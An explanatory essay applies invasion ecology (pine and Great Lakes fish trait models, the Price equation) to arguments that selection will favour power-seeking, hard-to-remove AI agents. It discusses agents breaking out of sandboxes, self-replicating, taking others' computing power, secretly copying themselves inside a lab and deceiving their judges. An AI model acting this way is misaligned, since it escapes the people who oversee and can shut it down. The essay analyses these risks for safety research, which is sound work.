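# Which traits would let some AI agents spread and persist in open environments

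## How a species or an AI agent becomes established and spreads

A biological invasion happens when people carry a species beyond its native range and it settles and spreads in the new region. People move some species deliberately, such as crops, pets and garden plants. They move many others by accident, as when a ship takes on ballast water in one port and discharges it in another, along with the marine animals in it. Most species that arrive never spread, and ecologists have tried for decades to predict which ones will.

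An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, memory and tools that let it act over many steps without a person approving each one. Several researchers who study AI risk argue that once agents copy themselves and compete outside human control, natural selection will favour agents that are hard to remove and that seek power, meaning that they acquire resources, access or influence beyond what their task requires. Ecologists have long made similar predictions about which traits help species succeed in places that nobody manages. Applying their work to agents requires breaking "success" into steps, because a species or an agent can complete one step and fail at the next.

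### The stages of an invasion

For years, most plant ecologists described an invasion as a series of barriers that a species overcomes, while most animal ecologists described it as a series of stages that a species passes through. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) combined the two schemes into one with four stages (transport, introduction, establishment and spread) and barriers at each stage.

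During transport, a species crosses a geographical barrier such as an ocean. During introduction, it gets out of captivity or cultivation, though many insects, fungi and marine animals skip this barrier because people unknowingly release them straight into the wild. To become established, the species must survive and reproduce until its population can last without new arrivals. To spread, it must disperse to new places and survive and reproduce there too, usually in conditions that differ more from those of the first site the farther it goes. Blackburn and colleagues therefore treat spread as a series of establishments.

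The usual terms follow these stages. A species is *introduced* if people have brought it to a new place, *established* if it sustains a population there without further arrivals, and *invasive* if it spreads widely from where it arrived. Gioria, Hulme and colleagues (2023), in *Why Are Invasive Plants Successful?*, use nearly the same stages for plants, but call species that survive only for a time "casual" and established ones "naturalized".

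The budgerigar, a small Australian parrot, has reached different points on this path in different places. In Britain it is a common cage bird, so transport is complete, but escaped birds do not live long in the wild. On Tresco, one of the Isles of Scilly, a free-flying population survived and bred between 1972 and 1975, apparently only because people supplied food and shelter. In Florida the birds sustained themselves and spread quite widely, but their numbers then fell for reasons that ecologists had not identified when Blackburn and colleagues described the case. Because outcomes can vary this much within one species, the framework grades each population at a given place and time rather than the species as a whole.

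The Tresco birds bred without becoming established, and a population that nobody feeds can do the same. Populations multiply from year to year, so their long-run fate depends on the geometric mean of the yearly growth factors. Suppose a population alternates between good years, when it doubles, and bad years, when it loses 60 per cent. Over two years it is multiplied by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so it shrinks by a fifth every two years and eventually dies out, even though the ordinary average of 2 and 0.4 is 1.2, which would suggest growth.

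A species that fails to establish itself after one introduction may succeed after another. Blackburn and colleagues give the example of starlings in New York, where a later release succeeded after earlier failure. The outcome depends on the species, the place and the particular event, above all on propagule pressure, which is the number of individuals released, counting both the size and the number of releases. Blackburn and colleagues also insist that to learn why some species get past a stage, one has to compare them with species that reached the same stage and failed there. Comparing established parrots with all the world's parrots, for example, would mix up the traits that help a parrot establish itself with the traits that make people want to keep one.

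The stages apply to very different organisms. *Species from different taxonomic groups show similar invasion traits* (Heger, Haider and colleagues, 2015) reports data on 201 invasive species, from bacteria and fungi to vertebrates, all of which had faced the same sequence of difficulties. Different traits help at different stages. A dormant seed can survive a sea voyage, while an early age of first breeding helps a population build up after arrival. Deliberate human help also becomes less common at later stages. Transport was typically intentional for 59 per cent of the species and release for 36 per cent, but people deliberately promoted spread within the new region for only 9 per cent. Heger and colleagues chose the species for breadth, so these percentages are only a rough guide to invaders in general.

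### Spread and harm

In everyday speech and in much law, "invasive" means harmful. A 1999 US executive order, for example, defines an invasive species as a non-native one whose introduction is likely to cause economic or environmental harm. Blackburn and colleagues leave harm out of their framework because a species can do damage without being established, as a single fox did when it got onto Garden Island in Western Australia.

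*The invasiveness of an introduced species does not predict its impact* (Ricciardi and Cohen, 2007) found almost no relationship between how fast introduced species spread and how much they harm native ones. It compared rates of spread, in kilometres per year, for 67 species of animals, plants and large algae with the worst documented effect of each on native species. The scale for these effects ran from 0, for no demonstrable effect, to 7, for declines of more than 80 per cent in at least two native species in several regions. The rank correlation with harm was −0.04 for the average rate of spread and 0.02 for the maximum rate, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The share of introductions that led to establishment predicted harm no better. For example, goldfish have spread around the world without substantial ecological effects in most places, while an Asiatic clam hardly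 spread beyond San Francisco Bay but had strong effects there.

The test is limited because the figures for spread and harm could come from different regions, and because researchers tend to study slow spreaders less. Ricciardi and Cohen also accept that an invader's effects grow with its abundance. Their result is compatible with this, but it is evidence against ranking different species' harm by how fast they spread. Martha Hoopes and colleagues similarly found, according to Harvard Forest's summary, that the factors that predict whether a species will invade do not always predict how harmful the invasion will be.

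Spread and harm also need to be assessed separately for AI agents. An agent could delete a company's records in one afternoon and be switched off before it established itself anywhere. Another could run unnoticed on rented machines for a year without damaging anything. Predicting that some kind of agent will spread therefore doesn't tell us how much harm it will do, and a serious incident is not by itself evidence of spread.

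### The matching stages for AI agents

An open environment is one where no single party decides which agents enter, stay or multiply. The public internet is the main example. The owner of each connected machine can keep an agent off that machine, but not off the internet as a whole.

Most agents today are kept in something like captivity or cultivation. In both cases, according to Blackburn and colleagues, people give the organism suitable conditions, but in captivity they also take explicit measures to contain it. A developer who tests an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems, is keeping it captive. A business that gives an agent a browser, an email account and a budget is doing something closer to cultivation. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that define the model, takes it past the geographical barrier in one step, although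 somebody still has to run it.

To persist without its operators, an agent would then need to gain access to other systems, keep running, pay for or take the computing power it needs, and add more agents.

| Stage for a species | Counterpart for an AI agent | What can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and introduction | Gaining access to machines or accounts outside those its operator set aside for it | Sandboxes, passwords, patched software |
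| Establishment: survival | Staying in operation after the original task ends | Restarts, detection, closed accounts |
| Establishment: living without people's support | Paying for or taking its own computing power | Cost, identity checks, owners who notice the load |
| Establishment: reproduction, and then spread | Adding further agents, first on the same system and then on others | Too little suitable hardware, no access to the weights, defences that differ from system to system |

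An agent needs computing power roughly as the budgerigars on Tresco needed food and shelter. An agent that runs on its operator's account may start many copies of itself, but all of them stop when the operator closes the account. To be established in the ecologists' sense, it would need computing power that does not depend on the people who released it, either by earning money to buy it or by taking over other people's machines.

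An agent could create more agents in at least three ways. It could copy its model's weights to another machine, which for a large model means moving a very large file and finding specialised chips to run it. It could avoid both steps by starting new sessions of the same model through the developer's paid service, but the developer can cut off all of those sessions. It could also pass its instructions, notes and code to agents that run on a different model. In each case, the agent and its descendants form a lineage, linked by inherited weights, prompts, memory or code.

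Persistence depends less on reproduction for AI agents than for animals, so the comparison with biology is loose in at least one respect. A budgerigar population has to breed to last because each bird eventually dies of old age. A single agent does not age and could persist for as long as somebody or something paid for the machine. Evidence that agents persist is therefore weak evidence that they multiply, and the reverse is also true.

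### How far agents have come

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026), Oliver Sourbut distinguished four kinds of event that news reports tend to confuse: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do it every day, and Sourbut regards the damage, though very large, as mostly manageable.

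An AI agent breaks out when it leaves the confines its operators set. The essay *AI escaped its sandbox*, on the online forum LessWrong, defines this as finding a way to interact with a system that the sandbox's designers did not intend. The agent runs a sequence of commands that gives it more access, and people can easily miss this among the hundreds of commands in an ordinary test. The consequences range widely. 80,000 Hours, which publishes research and career advice on global problems, describes one of the more serious cases, in which an Anthropic model chained several steps together to get from a restricted environment onto the open internet.

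According to Sourbut, breaking in and breaking out have both happened, and his running example is the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. He classes full escape and insider infiltration as hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. In a full escape, an agent would keep running where the people responsible for it could not shut it down. In insider infiltration, an agent inside an organisation would abuse the access that the organisation had given it.

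Breaking in and breaking out both belong to the stage of gaining access described above. An agent that has done either may still be running on its developer's computers, at its developer's expense. To escape fully, an agent would at least have to stay in operation, and to last it would also need computing power that its developer does not control. On Sourbut's account, the public record as of October 2026 covers the beginning of this sequence but includes no agent that has become established outside human control.

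Insider infiltration fits the sequence less neatly, because an agent that secretly ran extra copies of itself on a laboratory's own machines would have computing power and descendants without ever reaching an open environment, somewhat like an animal that breeds unnoticed in a zoo's storerooms. Wiblin (2026) discusses an exercise in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic working out how a malicious version of its model Claude might set up such copies. In May 2026 the tester judged leading models very poor at key parts of the process.

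Nobody has seen a capable AI agent establish itself, which is some evidence that it is difficult, but much weaker evidence about the agents of a year or two from now. Capable agents have been around for only a short time, and their makers replace them often. Gioria and colleagues note that many non-native plants go through long lag phases, in which they are present but do not spread, before their numbers start to climb.

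### Sorting and adaptation

Natural selection operates in any population whose members vary, pass on some of their differences to their descendants, and leave more or fewer descendants because of those differences. In biology, a variant's fitness is the number of descendants it is expected to leave in a given environment. Natural selection doesn't require genes or living things, so people can also apply the idea to software.

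Small differences in fitness compound quickly. Suppose two variants of an agent begin in equal numbers. Each week, every agent of one variant leaves 1.1 agents on average, counting itself if it is still running, while every agent of the other leaves exactly 1. After 50 weeks, the better variant outnumbers the other by about 117 to 1 (1.1^50 ≈ 117). If copies did not inherit the advantage, it would have to arise again each week, and the ratio would stay near one to one.

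Agents vary in their models, instructions, memories and tools, and inheritance is easy because a computer can copy a file exactly. It is still unclear whether some agents will leave more descendants than others in places where people do not decide which ones to copy. That depends on the stages that nobody has yet observed.

When some agents succeed and others fail, the population can change through sorting or adaptation. In *sorting*, some arrivals persist and others die out. If a hundred different agents reach the open internet and ninety-five soon stop running, the remaining five will probably differ on average from the original hundred, even though none of the five has changed. In *adaptation*, a lineage changes over generations. Edited instructions, accumulated memories or further training produce new variants among an agent's descendants, and the variants that leave more copies become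 common. Unlike sorting, adaptation can produce traits that no developer built and no arrival had.

Invasion ecology deals mainly with sorting, in which species succeed or fail according to the traits they already have. Gioria and colleagues write that plants are usually expected to naturalise in regions whose conditions they already tolerate, a fit that ecologists call preadaptation. They cite a synthesis of the evidence which found that invasive plants expand very little beyond climates like those of their native range. Ecologists also study evolution after arrival, and the same review covers several hypotheses about it, including that introduced plants evolve into stronger competitors. But trait-based models, which use statistics to predict invasion success from a species' measured characteristics, generally treat those characteristics as fixed.

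If developers release some AI agents that already tend to seek power, and that tendency helps an agent last, sorting alone will make such agents more common among the survivors. If no released agent has the tendency, it can become common only after it arises in some lineage, and developers' tests before release would not have found it.

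## The argument that selection will favour power-seeking and resilient agents

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, set out the best-known version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry made a related case in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026). Müller studies how viruses evolve, Steels founded the AI laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Szathmáry is an evolutionary biologist who co-wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. Hendrycks wrote mostly about AI systems that companies and armies choose, use and replace, while Müller and colleagues worried more about systems that copy themselves where nobody is in charge. Evidence for one version does not always support the other.

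### Selection among AI products

Hendrycks claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection applies to AI because AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it: variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. AI systems vary because people adapt them to different jobs. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs and imitate their rivals. Some systems spread faster because more people adopt them. Hendrycks compares this with web browsers, where users abandoned Internet Explorer and competitors imitated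 Chrome.

Hendrycks expects some harmless traits to spread, such as accuracy and efficiency, but also some less harmless ones. A system that only appears useful may win customers as easily as one that is useful. A company will hesitate to switch off a system built into its daily operations, so such systems will tend to last. A system that gathers influence and resources may do its owner's work better, and the owner will then use it more. Hendrycks also compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and companies that refuse to use such agents may lose business to those that use them.

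Hendrycks argues that the help animals give one another doesn't show that selection would favour kindness in AI systems, because much of it goes to relatives or to partners who are likely to return it. AI systems are not our relatives, and he expects people to have little to offer them in return once they outperform us at everything. AI systems could then cooperate closely with one another and still leave people out. This argument is weaker while people supply the chips and electricity that every AI system needs.

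In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich summarise Hendrycks as predicting that evolution will give AI systems instinctive drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources. They reject this prediction for today's systems, arguing that developers breed AI much as farmers breed livestock.

### Selection in open environments

Müller and colleagues use "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves evolve. They distinguish a *breeder scenario*, in which people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce, from an *ecosystem scenario*, in which success depends on copying and survival in an open environment. They argue that in the ecosystem scenario, self-copying reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even among very simple programs.

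Their main evidence comes from experiments with evolving software. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray gave them no score to maximise. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes how parasites appeared that skipped the resource-intensive work of copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Tierra is good evidence that cheating can arise without a designer, but it is weaker evidence for power-seeking, because its parasites succeeded by leaving out code they could borrow, not by accumulating resources.

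A replicator can be dangerous without being clever. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more intelligent than itself. According to the press release, people and AI systems also draw on the same resources, so a system that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later divert some that people need. This could happen even if no single agent sought power. Rats in a granary can cause a famine although each rat eats only what it needs. The argument about resources therefore mainly supports a danger from population growth, which is separate from the danger of individual agents seeking power.

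Müller and colleagues also expect AI to evolve faster than living things. DNA mutates without regard to what would help the organism, whereas an AI system could reason about which change might help it and copy working code from public software libraries. It could also write what it has learned into the files that its descendants inherit. Animals mostly can't pass on what they acquire during life, so a blacksmith's children do not inherit strong arms. On resilience, Müller and colleagues argue that imperfect attempts to control evolving agents will favour the agents that evade control.

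According to The Brighter Side of News, the April paper acknowledged that no known agent could fully replicate itself, that people still maintained the hardware, and that the breeder scenario was less likely to end in catastrophe. Three months later, in *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cited a 2025 report of AI systems that copied themselves without explicit prompting and a 2026 report of systems that did so by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They accepted that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but argued that it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario. They called for immediate regulation under the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. The principle may justify acting early, but it does not make the harm more probable, and they also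 advised restraint in claims about timing.

The comparison with invasive species comes from the press. It appears in the headline of TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, but not in the institute's press release or the paper's abstract. The press release's examples are bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics and pests that become resistant to pesticides. Resistance is a case of adaptation, while most invasions are cases of sorting. If agents resemble resistant bacteria, the danger builds up after they are released, whereas if they resemble introduced species, it depends much more on what people release in the first place.

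### The premises

Put together, the two versions give an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI agents vary, their descendants inherit some of the differences, and some variants leave more descendants than others.
2. In open environments, the conditions that agents meet determine how many descendants they leave, and people's choices do not.
3. In most of these environments, agents that seek power or are hard to remove leave more descendants than other agents do.
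4. Their advantage is large enough to outweigh what developers do to build agents without these traits.
5. Therefore, power-seeking and resilient agents will become common.

People can check premise 1 by inspecting how an agent works. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest looking for five properties: the ability to create new instances; prompts, memories, tools or code that persist from one instance to the next; some means of changing them; pressures that favour some versions over others; and access to the outside world, such as through browsers or cloud services. One of their examples is an agent that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Its changes last, but a lone agent that improves itself is learning, whereas evolution would also require several agents with different changes, with some agents leaving more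 copies than others.

Hendrycks does not quite need premise 2, because he accepts that people choose among AI systems but thinks competition leaves them little freedom to choose well. Müller and colleagues need it for the ecosystem scenario. A study of which AI products companies buy would therefore be relevant to Hendrycks's version of the argument, but hardly relevant to an agent that has escaped its operators.

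Premise 3 depends heavily on the words "in most of these environments", because a trait can help in one environment and hurt in another. An agent that takes over extra computing power benefits if the owner never reads the electricity bill, but gets caught if the owner does. Showing that power-seeking is favoured in general would require knowing how common each kind of environment is.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may look, because power-seeking can become common among surviving agents even if few agents survive. Suppose a thousand agents reach the open internet, ten survive, and nine of those seek power. Those nine agents may do little harm.

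### A separate argument from goals

Many people who expect AI systems to seek power base that expectation on *instrumental convergence* rather than evolution. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help with almost any final goal. An agent intelligent enough to notice this would pursue those aims whatever its developers had asked it to do. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's slogan for it: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry finds the idea weak and speculative, and thinks natural selection is the better-established route to selfish behaviour.

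The two arguments apply to different agents. Instrumental convergence could apply to a single agent that nobody ever copies, provided it has goals and plans ahead. Selection requires a population whose members inherit traits, but they need no goals. A simple computer worm that happens to survive clean-ups can become common without representing its own survival. The two arguments also need different evidence. If a model in a laboratory test resists shutdown in order to finish its task, that supports instrumental convergence, but it does not show whether such models leave more copies than others.

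The arguments can also work together. If capable agents tend to seek power because it serves their goals, selection can act on power-seeking from the start, without the trait first having to arise by chance. Its spread still depends on whether it helps agents last and multiply.

### The Price equation

The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect inheritance. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version for generations that follow one another in steps:

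z̄(next) − z̄(now) = Cov(f, z) / f̄ + Σ xₙ (fₙ / f̄) (z′ₙ − zₙ)

Here zₙ is the trait value of type n, fₙ is its fitness, and xₙ is its share of the population. A bar marks an average over the population, and z′ₙ is the average trait value among the offspring of type n. The first term on the right is the covariance between fitness and the trait, divided by average fitness. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term measures how far offspring differ from their parents, weighted by how many offspring each parent has.

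Suppose half of a population of agents is bold and half is cautious. Each bold agent leaves 1.2 agents on average in the next generation and each cautious one leaves 1.0, so fitness, f, averages 1.1. Let z be 1 for a bold agent and 0 for a cautious one, so the average of z is the bold share, 0.50. The covariance of f and z is the average of f × z minus the product of the two averages, which is 0.6 − 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Dividing by the average fitness of 1.1 gives 0.045. If bold agents always have bold offspring, the second term is zero and the bold share rises to 0.545. After twenty generations at these rates, it passes 97 per cent.

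Now suppose that a tenth of the bold agents' copies are cautious, perhaps because a developer's update reaches some of them. For bold parents, z′ − z is −0.1. These parents produce 0.545 of all offspring, so the second term is −0.0545. The total change is 0.0455 − 0.0545 = −0.009, so the bold share falls to 0.491 even though bold agents still leave more offspring than cautious ones do.

If the same process continues, the bold share settles at 40 per cent, where the gain from selection equals the loss from copying. The bold agents die out only if at least a sixth of their copies turn cautious in each generation, which cancels their advantage (1.2 × 5/6 = 1). With a fitness of 1.5, the threshold would be a third. Premise 4 is a claim about numbers like these, because whether selection outweighs design depends on how large the advantage is and how often something undoes the trait. Nobody has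 measured either one for agents in an open environment.

Imperfect inheritance can also increase the share of bold agents. Suppose bold and cautious agents were equally fit, but users stripped the safeguards from a tenth of the cautious agents' copies, making those copies bold. The bold share would then rise from 0.50 to 0.55 in one generation, slightly more than it rose through selection in the example above. So surveys showing that power-seeking agents are becoming more common would not be enough to show that selection favours them.

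A positive covariance also does not show that the trait causes success. Bold agents might run on a cheaper model, so their owners can afford more copies. The bold share would then rise even if boldness itself did not help them spread. Ecologists face the same difficulty when people introduce some kinds of species in much larger numbers than others.

Harris also uses the equation to ask whether average fitness has to rise. If the trait is fitness itself and copying is perfect, the change equals the variance of fitness divided by its average, so average fitness cannot fall. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem from biology. In the example, average fitness rises from 1.1 to about 1.109. With the copying losses, it falls to about 1.098, because the guarantee holds only if offspring closely resemble their parents.

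The fittest design may lose when offspring differ enough from their parents. Harris models fitness as a bell-shaped peak over a space of possible designs, with offspring landing at random around their parents. For designs that vary in two dimensions, the long-run growth rate is the height of the peak multiplied by 2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)), where ν is the square of the typical distance between parent and offspring divided by the width of the peak. If that distance equals the width, ν is 1 and the population grows at only 38 per cent of the best possible rate. On a peak ten times as wide, ν is 0.01 and the population grows at 90 per cent of that peak's best rate. The narrow peak therefore has to be about 2.4 times as high as the broad one to win. Experiments with viruses have confirmed that broad, low peaks can beat narrow, high ones. By the same reasoning, an agent that seizes computing power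 by a finely tuned routine could lose to a plainer one whose descendants still work after careless editing.

### Cowen's demand for a model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments even though evolutionary biology and economics both have plenty of formal models. He reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, and asked how well validated a model should be before a prominent researcher announces such a figure.

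Cowen wanted any model to include two assumptions. One is that people will, at least for a while, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. Few employers look for ruthless assistants, so ruthless AI systems may not spread. The other is that people can use principal-agent contracts, in which an employer who cannot watch a worker ties rewards to results. Such contracts might get the best possible work out of AI systems that cared only about their average reward. Systems that disliked risk would shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work. If AI systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them.

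Harris's model comes close to assuming that people copy what pleases them. People decide how much computing power each AI system's descendants receive, and this allocation is the system's fitness. But each system designs its own successors, so people do not control what the descendants are like. A single generation can bring a complete redesign, and no lineage ever returns to an earlier program, whereas biological mutations are small and roughly reversible.

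Success then depends on the *lineage exponent*, roughly the long-run average growth factor per generation of all a program's descendants. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but designs successors with a fitness of 0.5, while another has a fitness of 1 and designs successors with a fitness of 1.1. After ten generations, the first lineage has shrunk to about 0.006 times its starting size and the second has grown to about 2.4 times. Harris proves that average fitness in this model need not rise and may fall towards zero. But if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of founding a line of exact copies of itself, average fitness converges on the highest level that any lineage can reach. Software can meet the second condition more easily than animals can.

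Pleasing people is only a partial safeguard. Harris finds that if a system can gain computing power both by being useful and by deceiving the people who judge it, and the two gains add up, selection favours both. Harris suggests rewarding performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of relying on human judgement. The model does not cover Cowen's contracts, because its AI systems cannot adjust their designs in response to what people do.

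Both of Cowen's assumptions are weaker in an open environment but still relevant. An agent that sold services to pay for its computing power would still have to satisfy customers, while one that ran on stolen computing power would not. A better model would leave the main uncertainty in place, because its results would depend on fitness values that somebody has to measure. With perfect copying, the bold agents' share in the example above would fall from 0.50 to 0.474 in the first generation if their fitness were 0.9 instead of 1.2.

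### What ecology can test

Premise 1 requires that AI agents vary, inherit traits and reproduce unequally. Ecologists cannot establish whether they do. All living things have these properties, so the record of invasions contains no species without them for comparison. Premise 2 is about whether people keep control over which agents spread, which depends on security, law and the price of computing power.

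Ecology offers partial evidence on premise 4. Crops and livestock that escape into the wild carry traits people bred into them, and researchers can observe how long those traits last once breeding stops. The comparison is limited because a developer who can rewrite an agent's instructions has much more control over the result than a farmer who selects for larger fruit. An escaped agent might also be able to rewrite itself, which a crop cannot do.

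Of the argument's premises, ecologists can test premise 3 most directly, because they have spent decades studying similar claims that species with certain traits succeed in most of the places where people introduce them. They can measure the traits of many species, record which ones established themselves and which failed, and check how often a rule found in one region holds in another. Traits such as seed size are much easier to measure than a tendency to seek power. No plant seeks power, although fast growth and crowding out neighbours come close, so the ecological record cannot show whether power-seeking in particular helps an agent to spread.

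## Trait-based models of invasive plants and fish

Ecologists first listed traits that looked useful to an invader. Later they built trait-based models by comparing species that had invaded with species that had not, and calculating how much weight to give each trait.

### Baker's ideal weed

The botanist Herbert Baker studied the plants that come up on ploughed fields, roadsides and waste ground. In 1965 he described an imaginary "ideal weed" with every trait that helps a plant in such places. He returned to the idea in *The Evolution of Weeds* (1974) with a list of a dozen traits.

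The ideal weed's seeds can sprout in many conditions but do not all sprout at once. Some lie in the soil for years, so a farmer who clears the field kills only the plants that have already come up. The weed flowers early and sets seed for as long as conditions allow, producing many seeds in good conditions and some even in poor ones. It can fertilise itself, so a single arrival can found a population, but it also crosses with other plants, which keeps its offspring varied. It relies on wind or unspecialised insects for crossing, and these are available almost anywhere. Its seeds travel both short and long distances. If it lives for several years, it regrows from fragments and snaps when pulled, leaving the root behind. It also competes by methods such as smothering or poisoning its neighbours.

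Only the last item involves attacking competitors. Several of the others, such as dormant seeds and brittle stems, make the weed hard to remove.

Baker thought that probably no real plant had all these traits. One reason is that the traits compete for the same material, so a plant cannot use what goes into its poisons to make seeds. The list also has no weights, so we cannot use it to tell whether a plant with six of the traits is a greater risk than a plant with five others.

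### How a discriminant function works

The weights come from discriminant analysis, a method the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936. A researcher sorts species with known outcomes into two groups and measures the same traits in each species. A computer then finds the weighted sum of the traits that puts the two groups' average scores as far apart as possible relative to the scatter of scores within each group. The researcher sets a cut-off, often halfway between the two averages, and can then score a species whose outcome is unknown.

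Suppose that invasive trees first produce seed at 5 years on average and non-invasive trees at 15, with a standard deviation of 5 years in each group, so the averages are two standard deviations apart. Suppose the groups' average seed masses are one standard deviation apart. If the two traits are unrelated within each group, the combined score separates the averages by √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24 standard deviations. If the distributions are bell-shaped and the cut-off is halfway between the averages, seed mass alone would misclassify about 31 per cent of species, age alone 16 per cent, and the two together 13 per cent. Adding seed mass to age therefore improves the classification only a little, and it would usually help even less if trees with heavy seeds also tended to mature late.

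### The pine model

Rejmánek and Richardson (1996), in *What Attributes Make Some Plant Species More Invasive?*, applied this method to 24 species of pine, half of them invasive and half not. Foresters had spread both halves to a similar extent for at least a century, so both had had similar opportunities to invade. From a large number of biological features, the two ecologists found that three were enough to separate the groups. Richardson (2006), in *Pinus*, gives the function as:

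Z = 19.77 − 0.51√M − 3.14√J − 1.21S

M is the average seed mass in milligrams. J is the minimum juvenile period, the number of years between germination and first reproduction. S is the average number of years between large seed crops. A positive Z indicates an invasive species and a negative Z a non-invasive one.

The Monterey pine has invaded several continents. With rough values of 30 milligrams, 5 years and 1 year, its score is 19.77 − 2.79 − 7.02 − 1.21 = 8.75. The sugar pine of western North America has not become invasive where people have planted it. With rough values of 200 milligrams, 40 years and 4 years, its score is 19.77 − 7.21 − 19.86 − 4.84 = −12.14. About three-fifths of the gap comes from the difference in the age at which they first reproduce.

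Light seeds travel farther on the wind, and a tree can make more of them from the same material. A tree that matures early can drop seed before the next fire kills it. Frequent large crops make seed more likely to be falling when a patch of ground is clear. These three traits go together with fast growth, although none of them directly measures how much a pine takes from its neighbours. Richardson describes a study of 29 pines in which species with higher scores had faster-growing seedlings.

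Matzek (2012), in *Trait Values, Not Trait Plasticity, Best Explain Invasive Species' Performance*, grew seedlings of five invasive and five non-invasive pines for twelve weeks with scarce or plentiful nitrogen. The invasive species grew faster, especially with plentiful nitrogen, and differed from the non-invasive species in 13 of 17 traits, including photosynthesis and nutrient uptake. Baker had expected good invaders to be unusually plastic, meaning able to adjust their form or function to suit their surroundings. Matzek found no significant difference in plasticity for any of the 17 traits, although ten species are too few to rule out a modest difference.

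According to Richardson, the pine function also predicted invasiveness accurately in other conifers and in woody flowering plants. He attributes this partly to how simply pines reproduce. Wind carries their pollen and most of their seeds, and people have already brought the soil fungi that pines need to much of the southern hemisphere. Most other woody plants depend more on animals or other partners, which may be missing in a new region. Animals can also spread a plant that the function would rate as harmless. In a later survey of conifers, Rejmánek and Richardson found that animals had spread the stone pine and the common yew, which otherwise have the traits of non-invasive species.

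Two later studies found the score less useful. *What determines pine naturalization* (2012) examined which of the world's pines people had brought to New Zealand and Great Britain, and which of those had naturalised. The strongest predictors of naturalisation in both countries were how much foresters used a species and how well its home climate matched the new one. The pine score and the individual traits were much weaker predictors. *Dispersal potential rather than risk assessment scores predict the spread rate* (Wyse and Hulme, 2021) examined how fast ten pines already naturalised in New Zealand had spread. Models of how far the wind would carry the seeds predicted the rates, but the pine score, Australia's official weed assessment and expert opinion did not.

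These results are compatible with the 1996 study because the two address different questions. Rejmánek and Richardson chose species with similar planting histories, so differences in planting could explain little of the outcome. In New Zealand and Britain, foresters had planted some pines far more than others. Foresters also favor some of the traits that help pines invade, so part of the effect that a model attributes to forestry may be due to those traits.

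### The Great Lakes fish model

In 2002 the ecologists Cynthia Kolar and David Lodge built a similar model for alien fish in the Great Lakes of North America. They identified 24 species that had become established there and 21 introduced species that had not. For each, they collected 25 variables on its life history, habitat needs, past invasions and use by people. They surveyed fish managers and other specialists to decide which established species were a nuisance, and fitted a separate discriminant function for each stage of invasion.

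| Question | What distinguished the fish for which the answer was yes | Accuracy on the species used to build the model | Accuracy on species left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it become established? | Faster growth, wider tolerance of temperature and salinity, a history of invading elsewhere | 87% | 83% |
| Did it spread quickly? | Slower growth, poor survival in warm water, wider tolerance of temperature | 94% | 90% |
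| Is it a nuisance? | Smaller eggs, wider tolerance of salinity, survival in colder water | 89% | 80% |

For the last column, Kolar and Lodge left out each species in turn, refitted the function to the rest, and predicted the outcome for the missing species. This is a fairer test because a function fits the species used to build it better than it fits others. For comparison, guessing "established" for all 45 fish would have been right 53 per cent of the time.

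The function for establishment was:

score = −9.80 + 0.070G + 0.143T + 1.584L + 1.460H

G measures how close a fish comes to its adult length by age two, T measures the width of the temperature range it tolerates, L measures its tolerance of salinity, and H indicates whether it has invaded elsewhere. Unlike the other three, H records earlier success without explaining what made the fish successful.

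Kolar and Lodge also built a classification tree, which sorts species by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a fish survives below a certain temperature. The tree classified 94 per cent of the fish correctly, but its accuracy fell to 82 per cent in cross-validation, which tests a model on species held back from it. A drop of that size is unsurprising with 25 variables and 45 species, since some variables will separate the groups by luck. The risk of such chance separation is greater when predicting spread and nuisance, because only the 24 established species were available.

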